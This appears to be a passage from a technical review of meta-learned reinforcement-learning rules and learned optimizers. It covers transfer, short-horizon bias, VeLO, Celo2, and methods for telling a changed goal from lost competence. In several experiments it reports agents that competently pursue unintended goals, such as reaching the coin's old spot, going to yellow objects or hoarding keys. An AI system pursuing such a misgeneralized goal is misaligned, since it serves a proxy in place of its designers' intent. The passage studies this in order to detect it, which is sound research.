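| Rule | What it reads | Where the outer loop selected it | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML³ | Inputs specific to one domain | Continuous control | Similar control tasks |
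| MetaGenRL | Reward, the agent's action, a value estimate | A few simulated robots | Other simulated robots |
| DQNReg | Reward, discount, value estimates | Three gridworld tasks | Control tasks, other gridworlds, four Atari games |
| *Discovered Policy Optimisation* | Advantage, change in the action's probability | Continuous control | Brax (simulated robots), MinAtar |
| LPG | Reward, endings, discount, the agent's outputs | 15 toy tasks | 57 Atari games |
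| GROOVE | The same as LPG | Gridworlds with high regret | Unseen gridworlds, Min-Atar, Atari |
| Disco57 | Reward, the agent's outputs | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same as Disco57 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

In this table, the rules with general inputs transfer to new domains, while the rules tied to one domain show transfer only to similar tasks. This supports the transfer view's claim about inputs. But the comparison isn't controlled, since the later rules also had more computation and better training tasks, and nobody would test a domain-specific loss on a game it can't process.

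### Rules proposed by language models

Many recent searches prompt a language model for new update rules written as code, test those rules, and prompt the model again with the results. This changes where the rules' generality comes from.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with others, using the drift function of Lu and colleagues as one of its targets. Evolution strategies produced a neural-network version of it, and OpenAI's o3-mini proposed formulas, starting from the one in PPO. They selected rules on a simulated ant or on MinAtar, then tested them on both and on several other environments. o3-mini's formulas did significantly worse than the networks on the tasks used for selection but did best on the rest.

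Goldie and colleagues weren't surprised, because the proposed formulas stayed close to PPO's. People developed and kept PPO because it worked on a wide range of problems, so a formula near it benefits from a far broader selection process than the single Ant task. The result for the networks is more interesting, because they received only the advantage and the change in the action's probability, which are about as general as inputs can be, and still fitted their training tasks at some expense to performance on others.

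The pattern doesn't hold for every target. With a simple learned optimizer, the language model's version performed best on both the training tasks and other tasks. With an optimizer that has about 20 inputs, the language model's version failed badly when the optimizer had no memory. With memory, it beat the evolved network on unfamiliar tasks, using a rule that was nearly a copy of Adam. Goldie and colleagues also tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each environment, which helped the language model's rules, and they ran each search only once.

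They also tried copying a learned rule into a fresh network by training it to imitate the original on synthetic inputs. For LPG, meta-trained on gridworlds and tested on MinAtar, the copies did better than the original on average, but the results varied a lot. They think the copying removes some of the overfitting. If that's right, LPG had learned some peculiarities of gridworlds despite its restricted inputs.

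In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) instead tried to get away from human formulas. They told GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to write complete training procedures without standard ingredients such as temporal-difference errors. After ten generations, the best rules came from GPT-5.2. One of them learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead in it, and trains the policy to copy the plans. The team scored the rules on five tasks during the search, then tested two of them on five more.

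On those five, this planning rule beat PPO on two, tied on one and lost on two. Its best result relative to PPO was 248 against 95 on Swimmer, and its worst was 1,604 against 3,163 on Walker2d. The team used returns to tune the rule's internal constants before reporting each score, even for the unseen tasks.

The outer objective here was the highest score at any point in training. The selected rules often reach a high score and then lose it before the run ends, but they still serve that objective well. A user who wanted a good agent at the end of training would have needed a different outer objective.

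### Is it the objective that transfers, or the reward?

LPG trained Atari agents to collect points although it was meta-trained only on toy gridworlds and delayed chains. On each new task, the rule receives the new reward at every step, so its success on Atari doesn't show that it retained an objective from meta-training.

The results above show that these rules are good at training competent agents from a supplied reward. This counts against one strong version of the proxy view, on which a rule selected on toy tasks would keep training agents to do whatever was rewarded there. The results are much weaker evidence about the parts of an objective that the reward signal doesn't settle by itself, such as how to weigh a large late reward against small early ones, or how bad it is when an episode ends. A learned rule has to handle these questions somehow, as DQNReg does with its 0.05 per step,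 and the outer loop checked its handling only on the training tasks.

To test this, researchers could keep the environment fixed and change only the reward, in ways that break the regularities of meta-training. In a game like Crafter, for example, one version could reward ending the episode quickly, another could replace frequent small rewards with a larger one at the end, and a third could multiply all rewards by ten. For each version, researchers would train one group of agents with the frozen rule and another with PPO, with equal effort on tuning, and score both by that version's reward. High returns on more benchmarks can't settle the question, because such a proxy does no harm where it agrees with the reward.

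If the rule's agents kept up with PPO's on every version of the game, the rule would be serving whatever reward it receives, and there would be little point in looking for a hidden objective. If they kept up on the ordinary game but became expert at staying alive when rewarded for finishing quickly, the rule would have a bias of its own that the reward didn't overcome, since PPO's result would show that the rewarded behaviour was learnable. If they learned nothing under the new rewards, the rule would be fragile, which is a more ordinary problem.

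Researchers could run a quicker check, with most of the training skipped, by relabeling the rewards in a batch of recorded experience and seeing which actions the rule now strengthens. They would first have to let the agent's predictions adjust to the new rewards, because the rule relies on those predictions.

None of this requires a new outer loop. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues have released the parameters of Disco103 with their code, and Jackson and colleagues' version of LPG takes about three hours to meta-train on a single GPU. LPG would be the better place to start, because anyone can list the regularities in its training gridworlds, including which objects tend to end an episode, and design the altered rewards to violate them.

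## Longer training and larger networks than the rule was selected on

A learned rule can also fail on the same tasks the outer loop used if training runs longer. *Evolved Policy Gradients* meta-trained a loss for a one-legged hopper with inner loops of 128 policy updates, then used the finished loss, which never receives the reward, to train new hoppers for 1,536 updates. The return declined once training passed 128 updates, and it eventually crashed.

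### Why the hopper crashed, and how the team repaired the loss

The outer loop scored hoppers only after update 128, so it could even favour a loss that gained a little extra speed by then but led to a fall later.

The team doesn't say what caused the crash, but two features of the loss could have. On the hopper, successive updates changed the policy by larger and larger amounts as the robot picked up speed. This speeds up learning over 128 updates, but if the changes keep growing, they will eventually ruin a working gait. The evolved loss has no built-in limit on the size of policy changes like PPO's, only whatever restraint helped within 128 updates. Its memory also changes at every update, and after several hundred updates it may have drifted to values that never occurred in meta-training.

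Making every inner loop 1,536 updates long would have made the search take about twelve times as much compute, so the team kept the inner loops short and changed how they started. An inner loop could now start with a policy sampled from those that inner loops had trained in earlier epochs, instead of always starting with a random agent. Some inner loops therefore covered what would have been a later stretch of a long run, and a loss that ruined competent hoppers scored badly. With this change, hoppers kept learning past the old limit.

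The repair supports the transfer view, that the horizon is an engineering limit, but only for one robot and 1,536 updates. The outer loop still scored only the stretches of training that its pool of old policies covered, so the result is little evidence of how the rule would do in a run ten times longer still.

### Other policy networks

The evolved loss receives the agent's action probabilities but not its weights, so it can train a policy network of any shape. The team evolved the loss with policies of two hidden layers of 64 units each, then tested it on the simulated walker with different numbers of layers and units and different activation functions (the formula each unit applies to its input). Agents with the new networks did worse than agents with the original one, but they still learned to walk to some extent.

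It's not surprising that the transfer was imperfect, because the loss's gradient on the action probabilities has to pass back through the network to reach the weights. In a wider or deeper network, the same gradient changes the probabilities by a different amount, so a loss adapted to one network will tend to change them too much or too little in another. LPG made a much bigger jump, from mostly lookup tables to deep networks, though its outer loop had included both kinds of agent.

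The main appeal of learned optimizers is that someone could select them on small networks with little compute, then use them on networks that need much more. People usually train larger networks for longer, so failures on training runs longer than those used for selection are especially problematic.

### Why short runs favour the wrong rule

The hopper's loss worked well up to the training length that the outer loop had tested. A subtler problem arises when the outer loop can choose between rules that work well early in training and rules that work well late. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem and worked out its causes in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*.

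Take a loss with two weights, $x$ and $y$, that is a hundred times steeper in one direction than in the other:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 0.01\, y^2\right)$$

Both weights start at 1, and the loss is lowest when both are zero. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies $x$ by $(1 - \alpha)$ and $y$ by $(1 - 0.01\alpha)$ at every step. Suppose the outer loop has to choose between a step size of 1.0 and one of 1.9.

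| Steps taken | Loss with step size 1.0 | Loss with step size 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0049 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.064 |
| 30 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.00067 | 0.00011 |

With step size 1.0, $x$ reaches zero at once, which removes nearly all the loss. The rest comes from $y$, which shrinks by just 1% a step. With step size 1.9, $x$ bounces back and forth across zero for a while, but $y$ shrinks nearly twice as fast. An outer loop that scored 10-step runs would pick 1.0 by a wide margin, but training for 100 steps with 1.0 would leave about six times as much loss as training with 1.9.

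The example is simpler than real training because it has no noise and a fixed step size, and these simplifications matter. Wu and colleagues explain that on a noiseless quadratic loss like this one, choosing the best step size and momentum (the share of the previous step to carry over) afresh at every step is not short-sighted, because it gives the lowest loss that any gradient method can reach at each step. With two weights, it would reach the minimum in two steps.

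This no longer holds when the gradient is noisy. Real training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, so the bottom of the valley appears in a slightly different place for each batch. With a step size of 1.0, the steep weight jumps to the latest batch's estimate of the bottom and takes on all of its noise. With a step size of 0.1, the weight averages over many batches, and its variance settles at about a nineteenth of what it is at 1.0. Cutting the step size therefore lowers the loss almost immediately. But the shallow weight now shrinks by 0.1% a step instead of 1%, and a short run ends before this slowdown matters.

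Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 weights. After 250 steps, the schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead reached a loss of 63.86, the best fixed setting reached 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. The tuned schedule kept the step size high for the first 50 steps, while the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and then reduced the step size.

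They also searched for the best rate of learning-rate decay for a small network that reads handwritten digits, scoring each schedule after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 training steps. When they trained networks for the full 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen on 100-step runs ended with more than a thousand times the training loss of the one chosen on 20,000-step runs. The networks differed less in how many digits they misread, though the 100-step schedule still left its network badly undertrained.

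The team gave the search far more computation than would be practical, to make sure that the fault lay in the score it was optimising. They point out that a weaker search can hide the problem by getting stuck on settings that happen to work, in which case a better search would produce worse networks. The proxy view predicts this when an outer loop optimises an imperfect score harder. The resulting networks, though, learn too slowly rather than learning some other task.

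Wu and colleagues expected any outer loop that didn't correct for this bias to fail on much longer runs. They suggested avoiding the bias by reducing the noise or by evening out the curvature so that steep and shallow directions need about the same step size.

### How people build and select a learned optimizer

For each weight in a model, a learned optimizer collects a handful of numbers, such as the current gradient, averages of recent gradients over several time spans, and their typical size. A very small neural network reads these numbers and puts out a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. In a common design, which Huang and colleagues use as a baseline, the weight then changes by

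$$\Delta\theta = -\lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants, usually 0.001.

To select the optimizer, the outer loop draws a task, such as classifying tiny images, and a number of training steps $N$. It scores the optimizer by either the final loss or the average loss during training, and evolution strategies then adjust the optimizer's parameters, as they did for the hopper's loss. Because long runs take a lot of computation, recent methods cut each run into segments of about 50 steps and improve the optimizer after each one, with a correction that keeps the cuts from biasing the estimate.

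Designers usually sample the run length $N$ so that short runs are much more common than long ones. If $N$ ranges from 100 to 2,000 on the usual logarithmic scale, half of the runs last fewer than 450 steps, while training a modern language model can take a hundred thousand steps.

### VeLO and its independent test

Metz and colleagues tried to solve the problem with scale. They meta-trained VeLO on thousands of tasks, including image networks and language models, and gradually lengthened the training runs to as many as 200,000 steps. VeLO also takes the planned length of the run as an input. This is a sensible way to address short-horizon bias, because an optimizer that receives the number of steps remaining can make large updates early on and shrink them at the end.

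VeLO's developers reported that it needed no tuning and was at least four times faster than a tuned Adam on half of the tasks in their own benchmark. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, checked these claims against five standard optimizers at their default settings, using four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one task and wasn't consistently faster. This is fairly damaging because leaving the other optimizers untuned should have helped VeLO, although four tasks is a small sample.

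They also found that VeLO's planned length needs tuning. When they set it to 75% of the available steps instead of all of them, VeLO reached the target training loss in time on an advertising task where it had previously failed. But on a molecular graph task, it settled too early on a poor solution and missed a target it had previously reached. The best planned length therefore depends on the task.

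Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO's own benchmark resembled its training tasks more closely than their benchmark did. *Celo2* reports that VeLO also failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. VeLO's outer loop was long and broad, so these troubles cast doubt on the idea that a longer and broader outer loop is all a learned rule needs.

### Celo2 leaves the step size to people

*Celo2*, from February 2026, meta-trained its update rule on four image tasks, with pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. This took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. Over 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the rule beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW (the common version of Adam that also slowly shrinks the weights), and it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters,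 about a million times larger than the networks in its training tasks.

Celo2's success seems to come largely from the parts that aren't learned. After the small network proposes an update for a layer, the program rescales the update to a standard size, so only its direction matters. A person chooses the step size, and a hand-written schedule raises it briefly at the start and then lowers it to zero. The team tried seven step sizes for each optimizer and kept the one with the best final result. This search is a small outer loop, run by hand over full-length runs, that sets the step size, which is set badly when it is chosen from short runs. An earlier version, Celo, learned the schedule too, and *Celo2* attributes Celo's failure on large models to this.

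Orthogonalization may also help Celo2 on longer runs and larger networks. This procedure, borrowed from the recent hand-designed optimizer Muon, keeps a few directions from dominating each update. Its effect resembles the evened-out curvature that Wu and colleagues hoped would make short runs a fair test. *Celo2* doesn't test that explanation. A simpler version without orthogonalization was also stable on a 124-million-parameter language model, though it performed worse.

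The most relevant test for learned reinforcement learning rules is on Atari, where game-playing agents were trained with PPO and only the optimizer changed. Gradients in reinforcement learning are noisy, and the data change as the agent improves, so this is very different from classifying small images. Celo2's agents did about as well as those trained with a well-tuned AdamW. VeLO's agents stopped improving at a much lower return, and Metz and colleagues had already reported similar stalls. All the agents were trained on PPO's loss with the same rewards, and VeLO was bad at lowering that loss in this setting.

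### Starting from later states, and a 160-step optimizer

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues returned to the idea that had fixed the hopper's loss eight years earlier. They argue that an outer loop that always restarts from random weights spends most of its computation on early training, which the optimizer soon handles well, and too little on later training, where it fails. Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss, just before the loss levelled off or diverged. The next run starts from a saved state four times out of five.

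On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the half-trained optimizer kept meeting situations it couldn't handle. ELO therefore starts meta-training by making the optimizer imitate a hand-designed one, AdamW or Muon, and then gradually gives it control. The imitation alone produced a large part of the improvement, and the saved states added an advantage that grew later in training.

The simple baseline optimizer gained the most from ELO. It trained an ImageNet model to 32% accuracy under ordinary meta-training and to 75% with ELO, just ahead of AdamW's 74%. Celo2 did much better than the baseline without ELO and gained about half a point with it. With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon on two smaller language models but lost to it on one with 1.3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers handle changes in model size less well than the best hand-designed ones.

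The outer loop in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* used 160-step runs and judged the optimizer's choices over only about 20 steps at a time, yet the optimizer stayed stable through 100,000 steps of language-model training. This seems at first to refute short-horizon bias.

Part of the reason is probably how little the optimizer can do. It stores averages $S_h$ of the gradients from different stretches of the past, and each update is a blend of them:

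$$\Delta\theta = -s \sum_h a_h S_h, \qquad a_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h a_h = 1, \quad 0 < s < 2$$

The optimizer sets only the shares $a_h$ and the overall gain $s$. No update can be larger than twice the largest stored average, and updates shrink as the gradients do. The optimizer can still diverge on a steep loss, but in far fewer ways than a network with unbounded output.

The headline results also depended partly on Adam. On the 100,000-step run, the learned optimizer ended with a loss of 3.46 against 3.81 for Adam alone, but with Adam training the model's input and output layers throughout. When the learned optimizer trained every weight, it ended at 3.89, worse than Adam. The same happened on a second language model, trained for 50,000 steps. Adam ran at its default settings, and tuning might have improved it. So the learned optimizer did not diverge on a run hundreds of times longer than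 those in its meta-training, but short-horizon bias may still have hurt its performance.

| Optimizer | Runs in meta-training | Hardest tests | Result | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Up to 200,000 steps | Atari agents, models above 600 million parameters | Stalls on Atari, fails on the large models | The planned number of steps |
| Celo2 | 100 to 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters | Beats AdamW on both | Step size and schedule |
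| Celo2 with ELO | Mostly resumed from saved states | The same kinds of task | Beats AdamW, loses to Muon on the largest language model | Step size and schedule, an expert to imitate |
| Gradient-history optimizer | 160 steps | 100,000 steps on a tiny language model | Beats untuned Adam only when Adam trains part of the model | Adam for the input and output layers |

### Why optimizers mostly stall or blow up

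In all these failures, the model learned slowly, stopped learning or fell apart. None of them ended with a model that had become good at something else, and there is a reason to expect this. At every step, the optimizer receives the gradient $g$ of the loss that the user cares about now. For a small update, the loss changes by about

$$L(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L(\theta) \approx g \cdot \Delta\theta$$

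so the update helps if it points roughly against $g$. It can be too small, and then training stalls. It can be so large that the approximation fails, and then the loss blows up. It can point in a poor direction, and then progress is slow. But the information about which task to learn comes from $g$. If the user relabels every cat as a dog, $g$ changes at once and the optimizer trains a network that calls cats dogs. A reward-free loss like the hopper's has no such input.

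An optimizer could in principle ignore the gradient and push every model towards one stored solution. This is hardly possible for an optimizer like Celo2, because its learned part is a network with only two layers of eight units, which applies the same calculation to every weight and has no input identifying the weight. A much larger optimizer, selected on one task and one architecture, might be able to store a solution.

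### What an optimizer can still decide

Even an optimizer that lowers the loss perfectly can influence which of many low-loss models training finds.

Suppose a model predicts a number as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its only training example has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a target of 1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its input, so it ends at $w = (0.1,\ 0.3)$. An optimizer that always moves both weights by the same amount, roughly as Adam does, ends at $w = (0.25,\ 0.25)$. Both fit the example exactly, since 0.1 + 0.9 and 0.25 + 0.75 are both 1. But if the second feature is missing from a new case, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first model predicts 0.1 and the second predicts 0.25. The training loss is the same for both models, so the difference in their predictions comes from the optimizer.

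Hand-designed optimizers also favor some solutions over others, but an outer loop shapes a learned optimizer's preferences and can select only for those that affect its score. VeLO's outer loop scored the training loss, so it did not directly reward solutions that also work on new data.

Huang and colleagues found a sign that this matters. When they trained image models on ImageNet with the random distortions that suit AdamW, the models trained with learned optimizers overfitted, doing well on the training pictures and worse on new ones. The learned optimizers needed stronger distortions, with six random changes to each picture instead of four, and then did better than AdamW. So the two kinds of optimizer led to models that generalised differently, even with the same pictures and the same loss. The evidence is mixed, however. In the ImageNet test by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO's training loss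 was more than twice Adam's, but its loss on new pictures was the lowest of all six optimizers. VeLO had fitted the training pictures less closely, so this result doesn't compare two equally good fits.

An outer loop can score models on data they didn't train on, as the gradient-history optimizer's did by setting aside a fifth of each training set. This favours optimizers whose models generalise to more examples of the same kind, but it can't distinguish between models that behave alike on those examples and differently on others. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks coins would have scored the same on new levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end.

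Researchers could test whether a learned optimizer shifts that balance by training CoinRun agents with PPO, half with Celo2 and half with AdamW, and always placing the coin at the right-hand end. They would stop when both groups earned the same return in training, then move the coin. If one group went for the coin noticeably more often, the choice of optimizer would have changed what the agents learned to pursue, even though the loss, reward and levels were identical. Each group would need many agents, because the random starting weights may matter as much as the optimizer.

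## Telling a changed goal from lost competence

An agent gets no reward in a CoinRun level if it falls into the lava or if it jumps over the coin on its way to the far wall. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) counted these outcomes separately in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the paper with the moved coin. They recorded a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and an objective failure if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

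Studies of learned rules, including the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, usually report only returns, which can be equally low for a changed goal and for lost competence.

### Two options and two features

Leike's slot machine shows the problem, and it becomes clearer with weights filled in. Suppose the outer loop learns a reward function for training agents, and every option has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The true reward is $f_1$. In meta-training $f_2$ always had the same value as $f_1$, so this learned reward fits perfectly:

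$$r_{\text{in}} = 0.2\, f_1 + 0.8\, f_2$$

Any other pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits just as well.

At test time, option A has the features (1, 0) and option B has (0, 1). The learned reward is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the agent learns to choose B and earns a true reward of 0. An agent that learned nothing and picks at random averages 0.5 on both the learned and the true reward. The table shows a policy-gradient agent that starts out equally likely to choose A or B and trains on the learned reward with a step size of 1.

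| Updates | Chance of choosing B | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

If both features instead have a weight of 0.5, A and B are worth the same to the agent, so it has no preference and averages 0.5 in true reward. An agent that learned nothing earns the same average, even though half of the learned reward's weight is on the wrong feature.

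A perfect return can also be misleading. If the learned reward puts a weight of 0.8 on the true feature and 0.2 on the other, the agent chooses A and earns the full true reward. But if a new option has features (0, 5), its learned reward is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for A, so the agent chooses the new option and earns no true reward.

Averages over many agents can also hide what each one is doing. Real agents learn from sampled experience, so an agent that is indifferent between A and B can come to favor one by chance. If half of the agents settle on A and half on B, their mean true reward is still 0.5, though none of them chooses at random any more.

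In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compare this situation to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer someone's reward function from their behaviour. Weighting two features 0.4 and 1.6 leads to the same choices everywhere as weighting them 0.2 and 0.8, so no experiment can distinguish these reward functions, and the difference doesn't matter. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to different choices, but only in situations where the features do not coincide.

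### What to check besides the return

The example suggests three checks for goal divergence. The agent's true return should be lower than a random agent's. The agent should score high on another reward that the experimenter specified beforehand. Both patterns should persist or strengthen as training continues.

A return below chance is evidence of a changed goal because an agent without skill can't reliably avoid reward. Koch and colleagues argue that incompetence can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong objective can reach arbitrarily bad states. An agent whose goal has changed can still score above chance, though. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin sometimes bumps into it by accident, while an agent that acts at random may never get that far. In such games, it is fairer to compare the agent with an equally skilled one whose goal doesn't involve the coin.

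The experimenter has to state the alternative reward in advance because every behaviour is optimal for some reward. Even a robot that lies on its back and twitches is optimal under a reward function that rewards exactly those twitches. Koch and colleagues exclude such cases by saying that a system has an objective only if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict its behaviour. For example, the description "it runs to the right-hand end" helps to predict what a CoinRun agent will do on unseen levels, while a list of its past movements doesn't. The agent also has to score highly on the alternative reward by some standard, such as the score of an agent trained directly on that reward.

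Longer training helps separate a changed goal from a leftover habit. In the table, the agent's true reward keeps falling because each update makes the agent better at the wrong thing. A habit that the current rule opposes will instead fade, even if slowly. If training has collapsed, the agent will usually score poorly on both rewards.

In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation, using a method by Orseau and colleagues. In a small gridworld, they listed one possible reward function for every accessible square, each giving 1 for being in that square. They then computed how probable a recorded path would be if it came from an agent pursuing one of those rewards, and how probable if it came from a "device", a system that responds to inputs without a goal.

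They tried this on four kinds of path. When a policy kept walking to the place where the goal used to be, its path was about eight million times more probable for an agent than for a device. A policy that got stuck when they moved its starting point had only a 7% probability of being an agent. The policy that walked to the old goal and a policy that found the new one both had a 99.99% probability of being agents. The calculation can detect that a system is pursuing a goal, but the return is still needed to show whether the goal is the right one.

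Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the method has practical limits because it's hard to choose a sensible list of possible objectives and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### The yellow star and the red gem

A maze experiment by Koch and colleagues shows competent pursuit of a goal more clearly than anything in the literature on learned rules. They trained an agent with PPO to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze. The levels were generated by a program, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. At test time, each maze held a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. *What is inner alignment?* calls this the best empirical demonstration of the problem that Leike had seen.

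An agent that finds its way to the star through an unfamiliar maze has kept its skills. Its behavior fits "reach the yellow object" much better than "reach the gem". If the designers wanted gems, the agent competently pursued the wrong goal.

However, this result concerns a policy trained with PPO's loss and no outer loop, not a learned rule. Like the CoinRun result, it is therefore evidence only about the gap between what a rule rewards and what the trained agent pursues.

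In the published version, the agent trained on a yellow line and then generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated why and found that shrinking the picture before it reached the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. So the agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

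They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. This cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than ten million episodes. They measured skill and preference separately. To measure skill, they counted the steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged 4 for trained agents and 96 for random ones. To measure preference, they recorded how often the agent reached one object before the other.

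An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, so measuring its preference requires a baseline. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the line. Reaching one object first in about 80% of episodes therefore counts as the strongest preference to expect. Without this baseline, an agent that always headed for the gem could appear to pursue the other object some of the time.

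The first agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the published version. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, most agents kept their skill. Many agents preferred the line, while others trained identically except for the random seed still preferred the gem.

The explanation is that each picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent could learn to find the line in either grid, and both worked equally well in training. An agent that relied on the green grid would find a green line just as easily, whereas one that relied on the red grid would go to the yellow gem. Agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one.

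For some of these agents, "things that show up in the red grid" would have described the alternative reward better than "yellow things." The choice of grid explained only part of the pattern, and it didn't explain how a few of the agents behaved. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

One diverging agent is weak evidence about the learned rule that trained it. A stronger test is to train many agents with the same frozen rule, and just as many with PPO on the same network. If nearly all of the first group pursue the same wrong goal and the PPO agents don't, the rule is the likely cause. If preferences in both groups vary from seed to seed, each agent probably acquired its own during training.

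### What a learned reward came to encode

The two-option example assumes a learned reward whose weights anyone can read. The learned reward in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* is a recurrent network, so Zheng, Oh and colleagues had to infer from its outputs what it encoded.

They trained agents in small gridworlds with an ordinary policy gradient, except that the reward in the formula came from this network. At every step the network takes in the agent's whole history, including the states, actions, true rewards and episode endings, and puts out one number. The agent trains only on these numbers. The outer loop adjusts the network to raise the agent's lifetime return,

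$$G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $T$ is the number of steps in the agent's entire training, over many episodes. Early episodes therefore count as well as the final ones. The team differentiated through five policy updates at a time and used a second network to estimate the return still to come. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

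In one gridworld, the agent had to find an invisible goal somewhere in four rooms. The goal stayed in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moved for the next agent. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. Hand-designed novelty bonuses also encouraged exploration, but they hindered the agent once it had found the goal.

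Another gridworld contained three objects, A, B and C, whose rewards changed between lifetimes. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1, the learned reward led the agent to visit A and C, in either order, in its first two episodes and then return to A. It discouraged visiting B throughout. In a third gridworld, where an agent needed a key to open any box, the learned reward led agents to fetch the key, though the key was worth nothing. Agents trained on the true reward never learned to open a box.

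In one version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the object the agent preferred. This made the agent less committed to that object, so it adapted faster after the swap.

The team then changed the agents. In the world with objects A, B and C, they reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down, and in another test they added four diagonal moves. They also trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, although the network had learned its reward by training a different type of agent. The learned reward helped all of these new agents. RL² had done better than the learned reward in the original setting, but both RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed actions.

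The paper's explanation is that a reward captures what an agent should do, while a policy captures how to do it. This fits the results well, with the team's condition that the learned reward carries over as long as the goal remains the same. The tests changed only the agent's means of reaching that goal. They show that a learned reward can still work after a change that ruins a policy's competence, but they don't show what happens when the goal changes.

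The published curves for RL² with reversed actions don't show whether its goal changed or it lost competence. An agent that heads for A and moves the wrong way might reach another object, or it might press against a wall until the episode ends. Recording where the agent finished would distinguish these outcomes.

The same gridworld would be a good test of a changed goal. B was never worth more than 0 in meta-training, so suppose a new lifetime makes it worth 1 and leaves A at 0.2 and C at 0.1. An agent that picks objects at random would average about 0.43, and an agent that learns to choose B would earn 1. If the learned reward still steers agents away from B, they will settle on A and earn 0.2, which is below chance. The alternative reward can be stated beforehand as the better of A and C. But the network might instead adapt, because it receives the true reward and untrained agents will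 sometimes collect B by accident.

Another test is to cancel the swap that the learned reward anticipates. Agents might then drift away from an object that is still good around episode 250, because the reward still follows the old schedule. If they soon returned to the object, the drift would count as a temporary lapse under the third check rather than a changed goal.

Koch and colleagues found that trained policies can also keep pursuing a means to a goal after it stops being useful. They trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, where only opening chests earned reward and there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent collected every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory. Collecting keys was a good proxy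 for reward in training, and the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests. A learned reward that leads agents to fetch keys could cause the same problem in every agent it trains, but the key-and-box experiment didn't include worlds with more keys than the agent needed.

### Working out what a loss favours

Anyone with a learned reward network can feed it a recorded episode and look at the numbers. A loss like EPG's has no such output, but its slope gives similar information. Let $z_a$ be the score that a policy gives to action $a$ before it turns its scores into probabilities. Then

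$$u_a = -\frac{\partial L_\phi}{\partial z_a}$$

is the direction in which the loss pushes that score. If $u_a$ is positive, the next update tends to make the action more likely in that situation. For robots that choose how hard to drive each joint, the same calculation with the policy's average output gives the direction in which the loss pushes the movement.

If the recorded experience resembles meta-training, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are equal, a loss that follows the wrong feature will produce updates in the same direction as one that follows the right feature. Researchers therefore need recordings in which the features differ, such as an ant walking right while its target is on the left. They could then check whether the updates strengthen the movements that earned true reward or the ones that would have earned it in meta-training.

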